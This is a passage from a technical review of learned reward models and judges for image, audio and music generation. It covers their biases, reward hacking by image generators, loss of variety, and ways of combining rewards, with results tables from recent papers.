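RationalRewards matches or beats its larger teacher model, which suggests that the human choices added information the teacher lacked. It scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark and six points lower on the other.

As a reward for FLUX.1-dev, RationalRewards raised the overall score on UniGenBench++ from 61.0 to 70.3, compared with 66.5 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 60.1 for a conventional reward without written reasons. The gain may be smaller, because averaging the ten category scores reproduces the 61.0 but gives only 67.9 for RationalRewards and 64.6 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Wang and colleagues attribute RationalRewards' lead over the larger Qwen3-VL-32B to its steadier scores, since an untrained judge may give two similar pictures quite different ratings.

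The written criticism can also improve images without training the generator. If any score is below 3, the model rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again. On one image-editing benchmark, this raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 3.52 to 4.01, while reinforcement learning with the same judge raised it to 3.84. On another, reinforcement learning did slightly better. The criticism takes about 0.4 seconds per picture, whereas training took around 384 GPU-hours.

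### Good taste, poor counting

A model can predict people's choices without reading pictures accurately. If the more attractive picture usually wins, attractiveness alone is a good guide. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, removed this shortcut by testing reward models on one picture with two captions, only one of them correct. They compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that they scored by its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture was a good image of the caption:

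| Test | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices between pictures | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| Same objects in a different arrangement | 66.9% | 83.4% |
| Attributes swapped between objects | 72.1% | 95.7% |
| Positions of objects | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Counting | 62.7% | 70.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens visual reasoning. They treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting point, but HPSv3's developers name the older Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may reflect differences between those two models. A second experiment avoids this problem because Su and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's pairs themselves, and its visual reasoning also declined. Changing fewer weights barely reduced the decline. Directly training the model's "yes" probability preserved most of the ability but lowered preference accuracy by two percentage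 points.

Their remedy, CrossPairs, adds training pairs with the same picture and different captions, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". Suppose a picture scores 2 points for its looks, plus 0.8 for its fit to the right caption or 0.3 for its fit to the wrong one. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two totals, 2.8 − 2.3 = 0.5, so the points for looks cancel out. The captions came from existing visual-reasoning datasets and required no new human labels.

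A small reward model with these pairs as about a quarter of its training data predicted 66.3% of human choices, close to HPSv3, and kept much more of its visual reasoning. When it picked the best of 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo, GenEval accuracy reached 64.5%, against 62.4% with the next-best reward model. This gain is modest, and it was measured with an object detector rather than by people.

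The same concern applies to RationalRewards, whose accuracy figures come from ordinary preference pairs. Its filter checks whether an explanation leads to the human choice, so a false explanation can pass if it leads to that choice. Some of the UniGenBench++ results are also uneven. FLUX.1-dev improved by 11 points on logic but only one on layout, and it lost two on grammar.

### Audio judges after TangoFlux

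In 2024, Hung and colleagues dismissed audio-language models as too noisy for building preference pairs. By March 2026, Li and colleagues were using one, Qwen2.5-Omni, to compute the reward for their sound generator Resonate. They asked it whether the clip contained the sound events described in the prompt and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. Scoring is quick because the judge produces only one token.

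This score had a correlation of 0.518 with human ratings, compared with 0.472 for CLAP and 0.575 for the newer Qwen3-Omni on the same clips. The feedback was still noisy, but less so than feedback from CLAP, which the TangoFlux team had preferred.

Li and colleagues also compared GRPO on new clips with DPO on fixed pairs:

| Training | Text match, judged by Qwen3-Omni | Production quality |
|---|---|---|
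| None | 0.651 | 5.92 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 0.676 | 5.92 |
| GRPO on new clips | 0.737 | 6.06 |

Li and colleagues used a different model for evaluation to reduce the risk of rewarding a quirk of the judge, but both models belong to the Qwen family, so the listening test described earlier is important. In that test, relevance improved and the experts' average rating for overall quality rose from 3.44 to 3.86, although each expert heard only ten clips per system.

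### A seven-part rubric for music

Music needs more than a question about which sounds are present. For *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, published in October 2026, researchers wrote a rubric with seven weighted qualities. Each has a definition, a list of things to listen for, and descriptions of what scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 mean. Here it is applied to two imaginary clips:

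| Quality | Weight | Polished, wrong genre | Faithful, badly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| Style and instruments | 0.15 | 2 | 8 |
| Melody | 0.10 | 8 | 5 |
| Rhythm | 0.10 | 8 | 5 |
| Structure and ending | 0.15 | 8 | 5 |
| Production quality | 0.15 | 9 | 3 |
| Overall musicality | 0.10 | 8 | 5 |
| **Weighted score** | | **5.75** | **5.90** |

The researchers set the weights by hand to emphasise the prompt. With slightly different weights, the polished clip would win.

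Three open models served as judges without extra training: Music Flamingo, which specialises in music, and the general-purpose Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. The generators were MusicGen-small, which is autoregressive, and ACE-Step v1, which uses flow matching. For DPO, each generator made six clips for each of 4,416 prompts. The researchers paired the two best clips with the two worst and kept only pairs with a large enough score gap.

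They compared these pairs with pairs ranked by a single automatic metric: CLAP, SongEval (predicted musicians' ratings) or Audiobox-Aesthetics (predicted audio quality). The table shows how each score changed on MusicGen-small:

| Source of the pairs | CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +0.013 | +0.051 | −0.187 |
| SongEval | +0.005 | +0.195 | −0.345 |
| Audiobox | −0.019 | −0.053 | +0.584 |
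| Rubric, Music Flamingo | +0.006 | +0.010 | +0.035 |
| Rubric, Qwen2-Audio | +0.005 | +0.022 | +0.032 |
| Rubric, Qwen3-Omni | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.031 |

Training on any single metric raised that metric's score and lowered at least one other, while training on the rubric pairs raised all three with every judge. But the rubric gains are tiny. A rise of 0.03 in the Audiobox score, from about 6.5, is about half a percent. The rubric runs also changed the generator much less than the metric runs did, so they had less opportunity to make it worse. A fairer test would compare the runs after equal amounts of change.

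Qwen2-Audio was already available when the TangoFlux team dismissed general-purpose models as judges. For MusicGen-small, the gap requirement left only 650 of 17,664 possible pairs. Developers may therefore be able to build preference pairs from noisy feedback if they discard most of it, although the small gains are weak evidence for this.

On ACE-Step, DPO had almost no effect. DiffusionNFT had much larger effects, and they depended on the judge and on whether it scored all seven qualities in one answer or each in a separate conversation:

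| Judge | Scoring | CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Flamingo | Together | −0.039 | −0.225 | −0.921 |
| Music Flamingo | Separately | +0.013 | +0.053 | +0.192 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Together | −0.058 | +1.198 | +0.885 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Separately | −0.075 | +0.606 | +0.514 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Together | +0.008 | +0.020 | +0.418 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Separately | +0.018 | +0.106 | +0.339 |

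When Music Flamingo scored all seven qualities together, it gave them the same number on more than 98% of clips. The music got worse on all three outside measures, even though Music Flamingo's own scores rose for every quality. With Qwen2-Audio as judge, ACE-Step's music became more polished but matched the prompts less well, and its CLAP score fell by a quarter to a third. Only Qwen3-Omni improved all three measures with both methods.

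For the listening test, the researchers chose the version trained with Qwen3-Omni's separate scores. Seven listeners compared it with the untrained model 52 times, across 40 prompts, and preferred the trained model in 36 comparisons (69%). A sign test gives p = 0.008, but it treats all 52 judgements as independent. The 95% interval, which allows for repeated listeners and prompts, runs from 48% to 89%, which includes an even split. The result is encouraging, but a larger panel needs to confirm it.

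### When a measurement is available

The same study asked whether a rubric is still useful for qualities that software can measure. The researchers trained ACE-Step to follow a requested tempo, key or set of instruments, using either a rubric with Qwen3-Omni as judge or a specialised audio analyser as the reward:

| Attribute | Measure | Before training | Best with rubric | Best with analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
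| Tempo | Score, 1 if within 5 beats per minute | 0.27–0.28 | 0.353 | 0.555 |
| Key | Share of clips in the exact key | 4.3–4.5% | 4.8% | 12.6% |
| Instruments | Score for requested over other instruments | 0.414 | 0.443 | 0.592 |

The rubric achieved about a quarter of the analysers' gain for tempo, a sixth for instruments and essentially none for key. The analysers had an advantage because they also supplied the final measurements. Even so, the rubric clearly failed on key, since guessing among 24 keys would be right 4.2% of the time. A trial before training had shown that Qwen3-Omni's scores did not distinguish clips in the right key from clips in the wrong one, yet its scores rose during training.

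### Order, length and loudness

A judge that compares two clips may choose based on their order rather than their sound. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) reports this position bias in every audio judge it tested. SpeechJudge, a model fine-tuned to assess naturalness, was on average 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct clip came second. Qwen2.5-Omni instead favoured the first clip.

Developers can detect position bias by presenting every pair in both orders. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) defines the position-lock rate as the share of trials in which the judge picks the same slot after the clips are swapped. If a judge picks "A" both times for 40 pairs out of 100, the verdicts on those 40 pairs contain no information about the clips. Averaging the two orders turns them into ties, which is better than training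 on them. Judging both orders also doubles the number of judge calls, which is already high when comparing all the outputs in a group.

Length also biases judges. In *AudioJudge* (2025), all the models preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equally. GPT-4o-Audio's rankings of whole systems still had a correlation above 0.9 with people's rankings, because the bias mainly affected close pairs. But a judge has to rank close pairs when all the clips come from one generator. Text judges seem to have improved more, since *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little length bias in 21 of them.

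Scoring each clip alone avoids order bias but can hide other biases. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), researchers changed one acoustic property of a clip at a time. Judges' comparisons often showed a consistent preference that was weak or absent when they scored clips separately. Their written reasons often used general rubric language and didn't mention the changed property. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that a judge is harder to exploit if it has to explain its scores, because the explanation may not describe what determined them.

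### Ties and missing criteria

Many judges give equal scores to outputs that people can tell apart. In a safety test of image judges reported by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o was right whenever it gave the two images in a pair different scores. Its accuracy was 35.3% when ties counted as errors, which means it tied on about 65% of pairs. GPT-4o is an old model, but the identical scores from Music Flamingo show the same problem in a recent one.

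Asking about each quality separately fixed much of this for Music Flamingo, but took seven requests per clip instead of one. Developers can also test a judge before training. The music researchers used 150 clips with known tempo, key and instruments to check whether a judge gave every clip the same number and whether it scored correct clips higher. They also replaced the instruments requested in the prompt with different ones, which should have lowered the score.

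These checks can't show whether the rubric contains the right criteria. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) looks for missing criteria in image pairs where the rubric's preference differs from the human choice. A vision-language model receives both images and the human choice, suggests what the rubric lacks, and writes a new criterion. The method then refits the weights to human choices and drops criteria that add little. The resulting rubric depends less on its designer, but the method again requires preference data and produces a single set of weights for everyone.

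*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lets the criteria vary by user instead. Its benchmark includes text-to-image and text-to-audio pairs, each with a written preference, so the right answer depends on what that user wants. Its training data include 69,000 pairs with written preferences, but none for generated audio.

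## How image generators exploit learned rewards

Researchers often apply the term reward hacking to any rise in the proxy that brings no improvement. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, adopt a stricter definition from earlier theoretical work: optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that lowers the expected true reward. They call the difference between the two rewards the proxy gap:

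Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the picture, r* is how much people value the picture and r̃ is the proxy reward. Nobody can observe r*, and learned scores have no natural zero, so the gap between r* and r̃ can't be measured for a single picture. In practice, the order in which the proxy ranks pictures matters most. If people value picture A at 6 and picture B at 4, but the proxy scores them 6 and 7.5, training moves the generator towards B.

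### Noise, wrong goals and overfitting

Random errors in a learned reward mostly average out, as they do with imperfect checkers. A generator can exploit the reward only if the errors depend on something the generator can reproduce, such as saturated colour.

A wrongly chosen goal can also ruin pictures, even when the reward measures that goal perfectly. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, includes an example of this problem and one of reward hacking. When the reward was for pictures that are hard to compress, the generator ended up producing noise with no recognisable content. Noise is hard to compress, so the reward was accurate even though the goal was wrong. In another experiment, a vision-language model checked whether pictures showed the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write the number into the picture, and one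 image of eight turtles carried the words "sixx ttutttas". This was reward hacking because the goal was sensible, but the generator exploited the checker's tendency to be misled by text in the picture.

*Trust Your Critic* (2026) trains an image editor on two scores, one for carrying out the requested edit and one for staying consistent with the original picture. The editor learned to return pictures close to the original. The paper calls this reward hacking, although the consistency score was correct to rate those pictures highly. The problem was the formula that combined the two scores, and a different formula fixed it.

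In ordinary overfitting, a generator does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones, and the proxy reward can reveal this because it drops on the new prompts. When a generator hacks the reward, the reward usually stays high on new prompts too, since a trick such as brighter colours raises it for almost any prompt. Detecting reward hacking therefore requires another judge, ideally a person.

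### How quality falls as the score rises

Reward and image quality often improve together at first, because the worst images are bad by any standard. Once the easy improvements run out, quality levels off or falls, but the reward can still rise through features that were only correlated with quality in the reward model's training data.

Ban and colleagues saw this pattern in their FLUX.2-dev runs. They noticed that some reward models encouraged unrequested garbled text, and that images drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon.

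Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, followed the process over 400 training steps with the CLIP score as the only reward. HPS and HP are two predictors of human preference that they kept out of training:

| Training steps | CLIP score (the reward) | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
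| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, the CLIP score rose with almost no decline in the two predictors' scores. Over the last 100 steps it gained only another 0.7 percentage points, while HP fell by 3.4. Both predictors are proxies too, so their decline suggests but doesn't prove that people would like the pictures less.

Best-of-N selection can produce the same decline without training. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) selected the highest-scoring of 16, 64 or 256 images. When they used similarity scores from BLIP-2, a model that relates images to text, the selected images looked worse as the number of candidates grew.

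### Janus-Pro under four rewards

The most detailed study of these failures is by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, a score trained on human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a language model that accepts images, fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
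- HPS and the detector together

Of the eight automatic scores tracked during training, each reward mostly improved those that resembled it. The detector and ORM runs improved on their own rewards but got worse on human preference, aesthetics and image quality. The HPS run improved on preference and aesthetics but got worse at including the right objects, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (a measure of text match) did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but more moderate gains.

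The images showed matching biases. Under HPS, backgrounds became vivid and colours over-saturated, and adding the detector didn't fix this. Under the detector or ORM, scenes became simpler, less varied and less realistic, and centred on the requested objects. Objects are easier to detect in a bare scene because there is less to hide them or be confused with them.

Structural faults appeared under all four rewards that Hong and colleagues tested. Tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, people had duplicated limbs, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. The researchers regard these faults as a form of reward hacking.

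### A test on 202 pairs of pictures

To find out whether the rewards could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but human annotators had marked only one as faulty. The table shows how often each reward gave the fault-free picture the higher score, with a tie counting as half in the accuracy:

| Reward | Fault-free picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
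|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA did worse than chance, which suggests that training on either could make faults more common. The detector and ORM gave most pairs equal scores, but when their scores differed, the fault-free picture scored higher in 78% and 74% of cases, respectively.

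Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. They prompt Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They found the wording of the prompt through an automatic search, in which a language model examined Qwen's mistakes on about 200 labelled images and proposed new instructions. The search kept the instructions that best separated images with artefacts from those without.

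The 80% may be somewhat too high, because the 202 test pairs may overlap with the images used to tune the question. Hong and colleagues don't state that the two sets are separate, although they are unlikely to be identical, since 202 pairs can contain up to 404 images. Tuning only the question leaves less room for memorisation than changing a model's weights, so some of the advantage over the other rewards is probably real.

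### Adding ArtifactReward to training

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. GPT-4o scored the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, such as one for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The table covers Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
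|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

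With HPS on the small model, ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. It also improved realism in every other comparison. Hong and colleagues attribute the aesthetic loss to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, part of the earlier aesthetic gain is suspect because it came from exaggerated colour. The results are more convincing because GPT-4o did not supply the training reward, but no human raters compared the trained generators.

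The table also gives only mixed support to the claim that every reward led to hacking. Training the small model on any of the four original rewards raised both its realism and aesthetic scores, so the pictures got better overall by GPT-4o's scores. The 7B model trained on HPS fits the strict definition of hacking much better. Its aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency with the prompt from 0.43 to 0.42.

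### Blind spots and biases

Hong and colleagues attribute reward exploitation mainly to blind spots in the rewards, a problem Wang and colleagues describe as lossy compression. A reward model reduces everything people care about in a picture to one number, so very different pictures can get the same score. If a well-drawn hand and a six-fingered one both score 0.8, training on that score won't favour the well-drawn one.

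The 202 pairs are direct evidence of these blind spots, and the gains from ArtifactReward suggest that correcting one helps. But a blind spot explains only why faults persist. ArtifactReward scores didn't rise meaningfully during training on the original rewards, which fits a generator that was already making malformed pictures and wasn't penalised for them. Over-saturation needs a different explanation, because HPS tends to reward vivid colour.

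Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show such a bias in a newer version of HPS in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. The model gave high scores to smooth, glossy pictures that didn't suit their prompts. When the researchers added the word "realistic" to the prompt, the score for a glossy picture fell closer to the one a person would give.

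If errors in the reward are the cause, better reward models should be harder to exploit. Kim and colleagues tested this using 27,500 images, each with three human labels for whether it matched its prompt. For prompts that specified a number of objects, a matching image outscored a non-matching one about 60% of the time with CLIP and 73% with PickScore. A corrected reward, which compares the score for the real prompt with scores for similar but wrong prompts, reached 81%. In human evaluations of text match, generators trained on this reward won about twice as often as they lost. However, reinforcement learning on it also lowered image quality, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the reward on labels mainly about text match.

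In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) enlarged their reward model from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and report less hacking and better pictures. They treat high reward variance late in training as a sign that the generator has not collapsed, reasoning that a collapsed generator produces uniformly high-scoring images. Results in *AutoRubric-T2I* make this indicator questionable. The rubric reward had low variance and gave good results, while HPSv3 had much higher variance and the pictures got worse as its score rose. Pictures also got worse under PickScore, whose variance was very low.

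### Drift away from natural images

A different explanation concerns the training method. Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static. Natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible grids, and mathematicians model this region as a surface, or manifold. In August 2026, Han, Liao and colleagues argued in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that preference training can push a flow-matching generator off this surface. They define drift as the trained generator making images outside the set that the base model can produce.

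In theory, DPO shouldn't allow this, because its exact solution only reweights what the base model can already produce. But training the flow-matching version changes the predicted velocities themselves. The loss also rewards a larger error on the losing picture, which pushes the generator away from that picture without directing it towards a safe alternative.

Han and colleagues prove that if a training step would move the image produced from a given starting noise partly at a right angle to the surface, then any sufficiently small step takes that image off the surface. This is because a smooth surface bends away from its tangent plane only by an amount proportional to the square of the distance. Over a distance of 0.01, the bend is on the order of 0.0001, while a move at an angle might leave the plane by 0.005, so the new point can't be on the surface.

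The theorem doesn't show that DPO updates usually meet this condition, and it applies equally to any other training loss. Taken literally, the definition also rules out drift for a flow model that starts from Gaussian noise, because with a smooth velocity field and exact sampling the model can reach every point in its space, even if the probability is tiny. It is more useful to ask how often images land far from natural ones. Drift can also help when the base model is weak, as Han and colleagues accept.

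They measured drift in a toy experiment, where the "natural images" are points on a curved surface in three dimensions. Two bumps on the surface are preferred and a dip is not. After 10,000 training steps, they drew 10,000 samples from each model:

| Training method | In a preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| DPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| DPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
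| DPO, β = 1, with a KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% |
| DPO, β = 1, plus the winner's ordinary error | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary training on winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

Plain DPO either pushed the model's outputs off the data manifold or learned little about the preference. Adding the flow-matching loss on the preferred sample to the DPO objective, as TangoFlux did for audio, largely solved this problem.

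Han and colleagues' own remedy, ThermoDPO-weighted, builds this error into the loss. In the notation used earlier, where t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for data, it is

τ · log(1 + e^(G/τ) + e^(t²·E_w/τ))

Here G is the winner's error minus the loser's, each measured relative to the base model, and E_w is the winner's error on its own. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds. Without the last term, this is the ordinary DPO loss multiplied by τ. The last term grows with the winner's error, particularly near the finished image, so making both errors worse no longer lowers the loss.

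In the earlier DPO example, model B had a lower loss than model A despite a larger error on the winner. With τ = 0.05 and t = 0.5, the new loss is 0.118 for model B and 0.108 for model A, so training now favours model A.

For real images, Han and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs ranked by how accurately a picture rendered text:

| Training method | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
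|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| DPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| Ordinary training on winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

Plain DPO again improved text accuracy, the skill being trained, but worsened every other score. ThermoDPO-weighted improved all four measures and had the largest average gain, 16.0% against 13.1% for ordinary training on winners. With text accuracy excluded, ordinary training on winners had the larger average gain, 9.0% against 5.5%. In a human comparison on 30 prompts, annotators generally preferred ThermoDPO-weighted on visual quality, but one of them was an author of the paper.

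The toy experiment shows that drift can happen, but the evidence that it causes reward hacking in real generators is weaker. A text-accuracy reward ignores the rest of the picture, which could explain the same decline without drift, and the image experiment has no direct measure of distance from natural images. Drift in a flow also can't be the whole explanation, because Janus-Pro developed over-saturated colours when trained with HPS as the reward, even though it has no velocity field to distort.

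### Other proposed causes

Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the use of one target score for all prompts. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, and they argue that pushing every image towards the same target makes the generator take shortcuts on some prompts. They write the usual loss as a constant target C minus the reward, but C has no effect on the gradient, so the choice of target can't matter by itself. A more plausible version of the argument is that training keeps pushing the score up after the images for a prompt have stopped getting better.

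Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, instead blame the practice of giving every denoising step the final image's reward. Their method, SGPO, uses the preference reward only in the middle of sampling. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise and late steps for staying close to the base model's image. SGPO did well in their tests, but keeping images close to the base model's would limit reward hacking whatever its cause.

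The sampler may contribute too. Liu and colleagues describe work showing that too much added noise during sampling leaves specks in the image, which a reward model may score as fine texture. *NormGuard* (2026) mentions a proposal that hacking comes from sharp peaks in the reward, where a tiny change to the image greatly raises the score. These explanations are compatible, since a reward model's error does no damage until training exploits it.

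### Why a per-image reward favours repetition

Loss of variety is a separate failure because it can happen even with a perfect reward. The training objective is the average score of individual pictures, so variety among them does not raise it. Without a penalty for drift, the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring picture every time.

Suppose a base model makes ten kinds of picture for a prompt, all equally often. One kind scores 1.0 and the other nine score 0.9. In the exact solution of the reward-minus-drift objective, the top kind makes up 23% of outputs at β = 0.1 and 99.96% at β = 0.01. Every score may be correct and each picture may be good, but at the lower β a user who asks for ten pictures will almost always get ten of the same kind.

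Chen and colleagues call this "preference mode collapse" and class it as a form of reward hacking. They attribute it mainly to biases in the reward model, which lead it to score one style higher than it deserves. Such biases make the problem worse, but the example above has no bias, so a more accurate reward model would not be enough to prevent the collapse.

Ordinary preference tests can easily miss a lack of variety, because a voter who sees one picture from each of two generators can't tell whether either would produce nearly the same picture again.

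### Measuring variety

A common measure starts with several images for the same prompt and takes the average distance between their CLIP embeddings:

variety = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of images

Four images form six pairs. If each pair has a similarity of 0.95, the variety score is 0.05, and identical images score 0. LPIPS works similarly but uses a learned measure of visual difference. Both measures can give high scores to bad pictures, because a generator that fails in many different ways also produces varied output. Researchers therefore need to report quality alongside variety.

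Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure whether a generator can still produce a range of images on request. Its 3,200 prompts explicitly ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts and lighting, with 800 prompts for each. The average distance instead measures how much repeated attempts at one prompt differ, so a generator could do well on one test and badly on the other.

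### What training does to variety

Using DivGenBench, Chen and colleagues compared FLUX.1-dev before and after training on HPS v2.1. DanceGRPO is another adaptation of GRPO to image generators, and D²-Align is their own method:

| Measure | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Faces (lower means more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
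| Artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Lighting and tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost three-quarters of its style coverage. Prompts for different people produced nearly identical faces, and prompts for black-and-white pictures produced pictures in the model's usual style instead. Adding a CLIP reward recovered much of the loss, raising Flow-GRPO's style score from 0.044 to 0.133. This is probably because CLIP penalises pictures that lack the requested style.

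D²-Align learns a fixed shift in how the reward model represents prompts, which has a similar effect to adding "realistic" by hand. The resulting generator was more varied than the base model on all four measures. Chen and colleagues report that the correction also helped other training methods, which supports their view that bias in the reward causes much of the loss of variety, at least on prompts that ask for variety.

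Earlier studies had found a trade-off between reward and variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes generators that lost all variety after training through the reward's gradient. The paper proposes using the base model again during sampling, which recovers variety without retraining.

How much variety a generator loses depends heavily on the training method, though. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared generators with about the same aesthetic score, and found that two established methods produced images with similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight, while its own method kept more variety. Yan and colleagues measured variety after training generators with several methods until their aesthetic scores were close to 6. The base model's LPIPS variety was 0.646. It fell to 0.517 with TDPO and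 0.601 with DDPO, but only to 0.643 with DPOK, which penalises drift from the base model. With SGPO it rose slightly, to 0.653, although two other measures of variety fell a little.

Reward and variety can rise together. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with LOOP, a variant that compares several images for each prompt. On prompts for a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah, PPO always had the least variety, while LOOP with four images per prompt had the highest reward and stayed varied. The test was narrow, with only four animals and an aesthetic score, but it suggests that some of the loss of variety comes from inefficient training and isn't an unavoidable result of a higher reward.

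## Combining rewards and limiting their exploitation

A second reward can protect against flaws in the first if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reward picks the better of two pictures 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If they always make the same errors, the second reward adds nothing. The 84% figure is optimistic for training, because a generator that keeps raising its score will eventually produce pictures that both rewards overrate. When Hong and colleagues combined a preference score with an object detector, for example, malformed limbs still appeared because neither reward reliably penalised them.

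*VoxAudio* shows how much can depend on a single reward. This model generates speech within a soundscape, such as a line of dialogue in heavy rain. It trains on four rewards, which cover the match to the caption (CLAP), transcription errors, predicted aesthetic quality and the timing of the speech. The table shows results for ordinary sound captions, including ratings by five listeners on a scale from 1 to 5:

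| Rewards | CLAP score | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Predicted production quality | Fit to caption, rated by listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.635 | 2.61 | 5.61 | 4.58 |
| All four | 0.657 | 3.47 | 5.78 | 4.79 |
| All except CLAP | 0.298 | 28.83 | 7.28 | 3.80 |

Training on the other three rewards without CLAP was far worse than using no rewards. The sound became cleaner according to the quality predictor but no longer matched the captions. The full set of rewards reduced transcription errors on a separate benchmark from 8.1% to 3.8%, but listeners' average rating for overall quality was 4.09 both with all four rewards and with none, and the difference in fit to the caption was within the margin of error.

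### How the widest spread takes over

The simplest way to combine rewards is to add them. Suppose a preference model scores four pictures for one prompt, and a checklist measures faithfulness as the share of requested details in each picture:

| Picture | Preference | Faithfulness | Plain sum | Advantage from the plain sum | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 1.27 | 0.08 |
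| B | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.36 | 0.82 |
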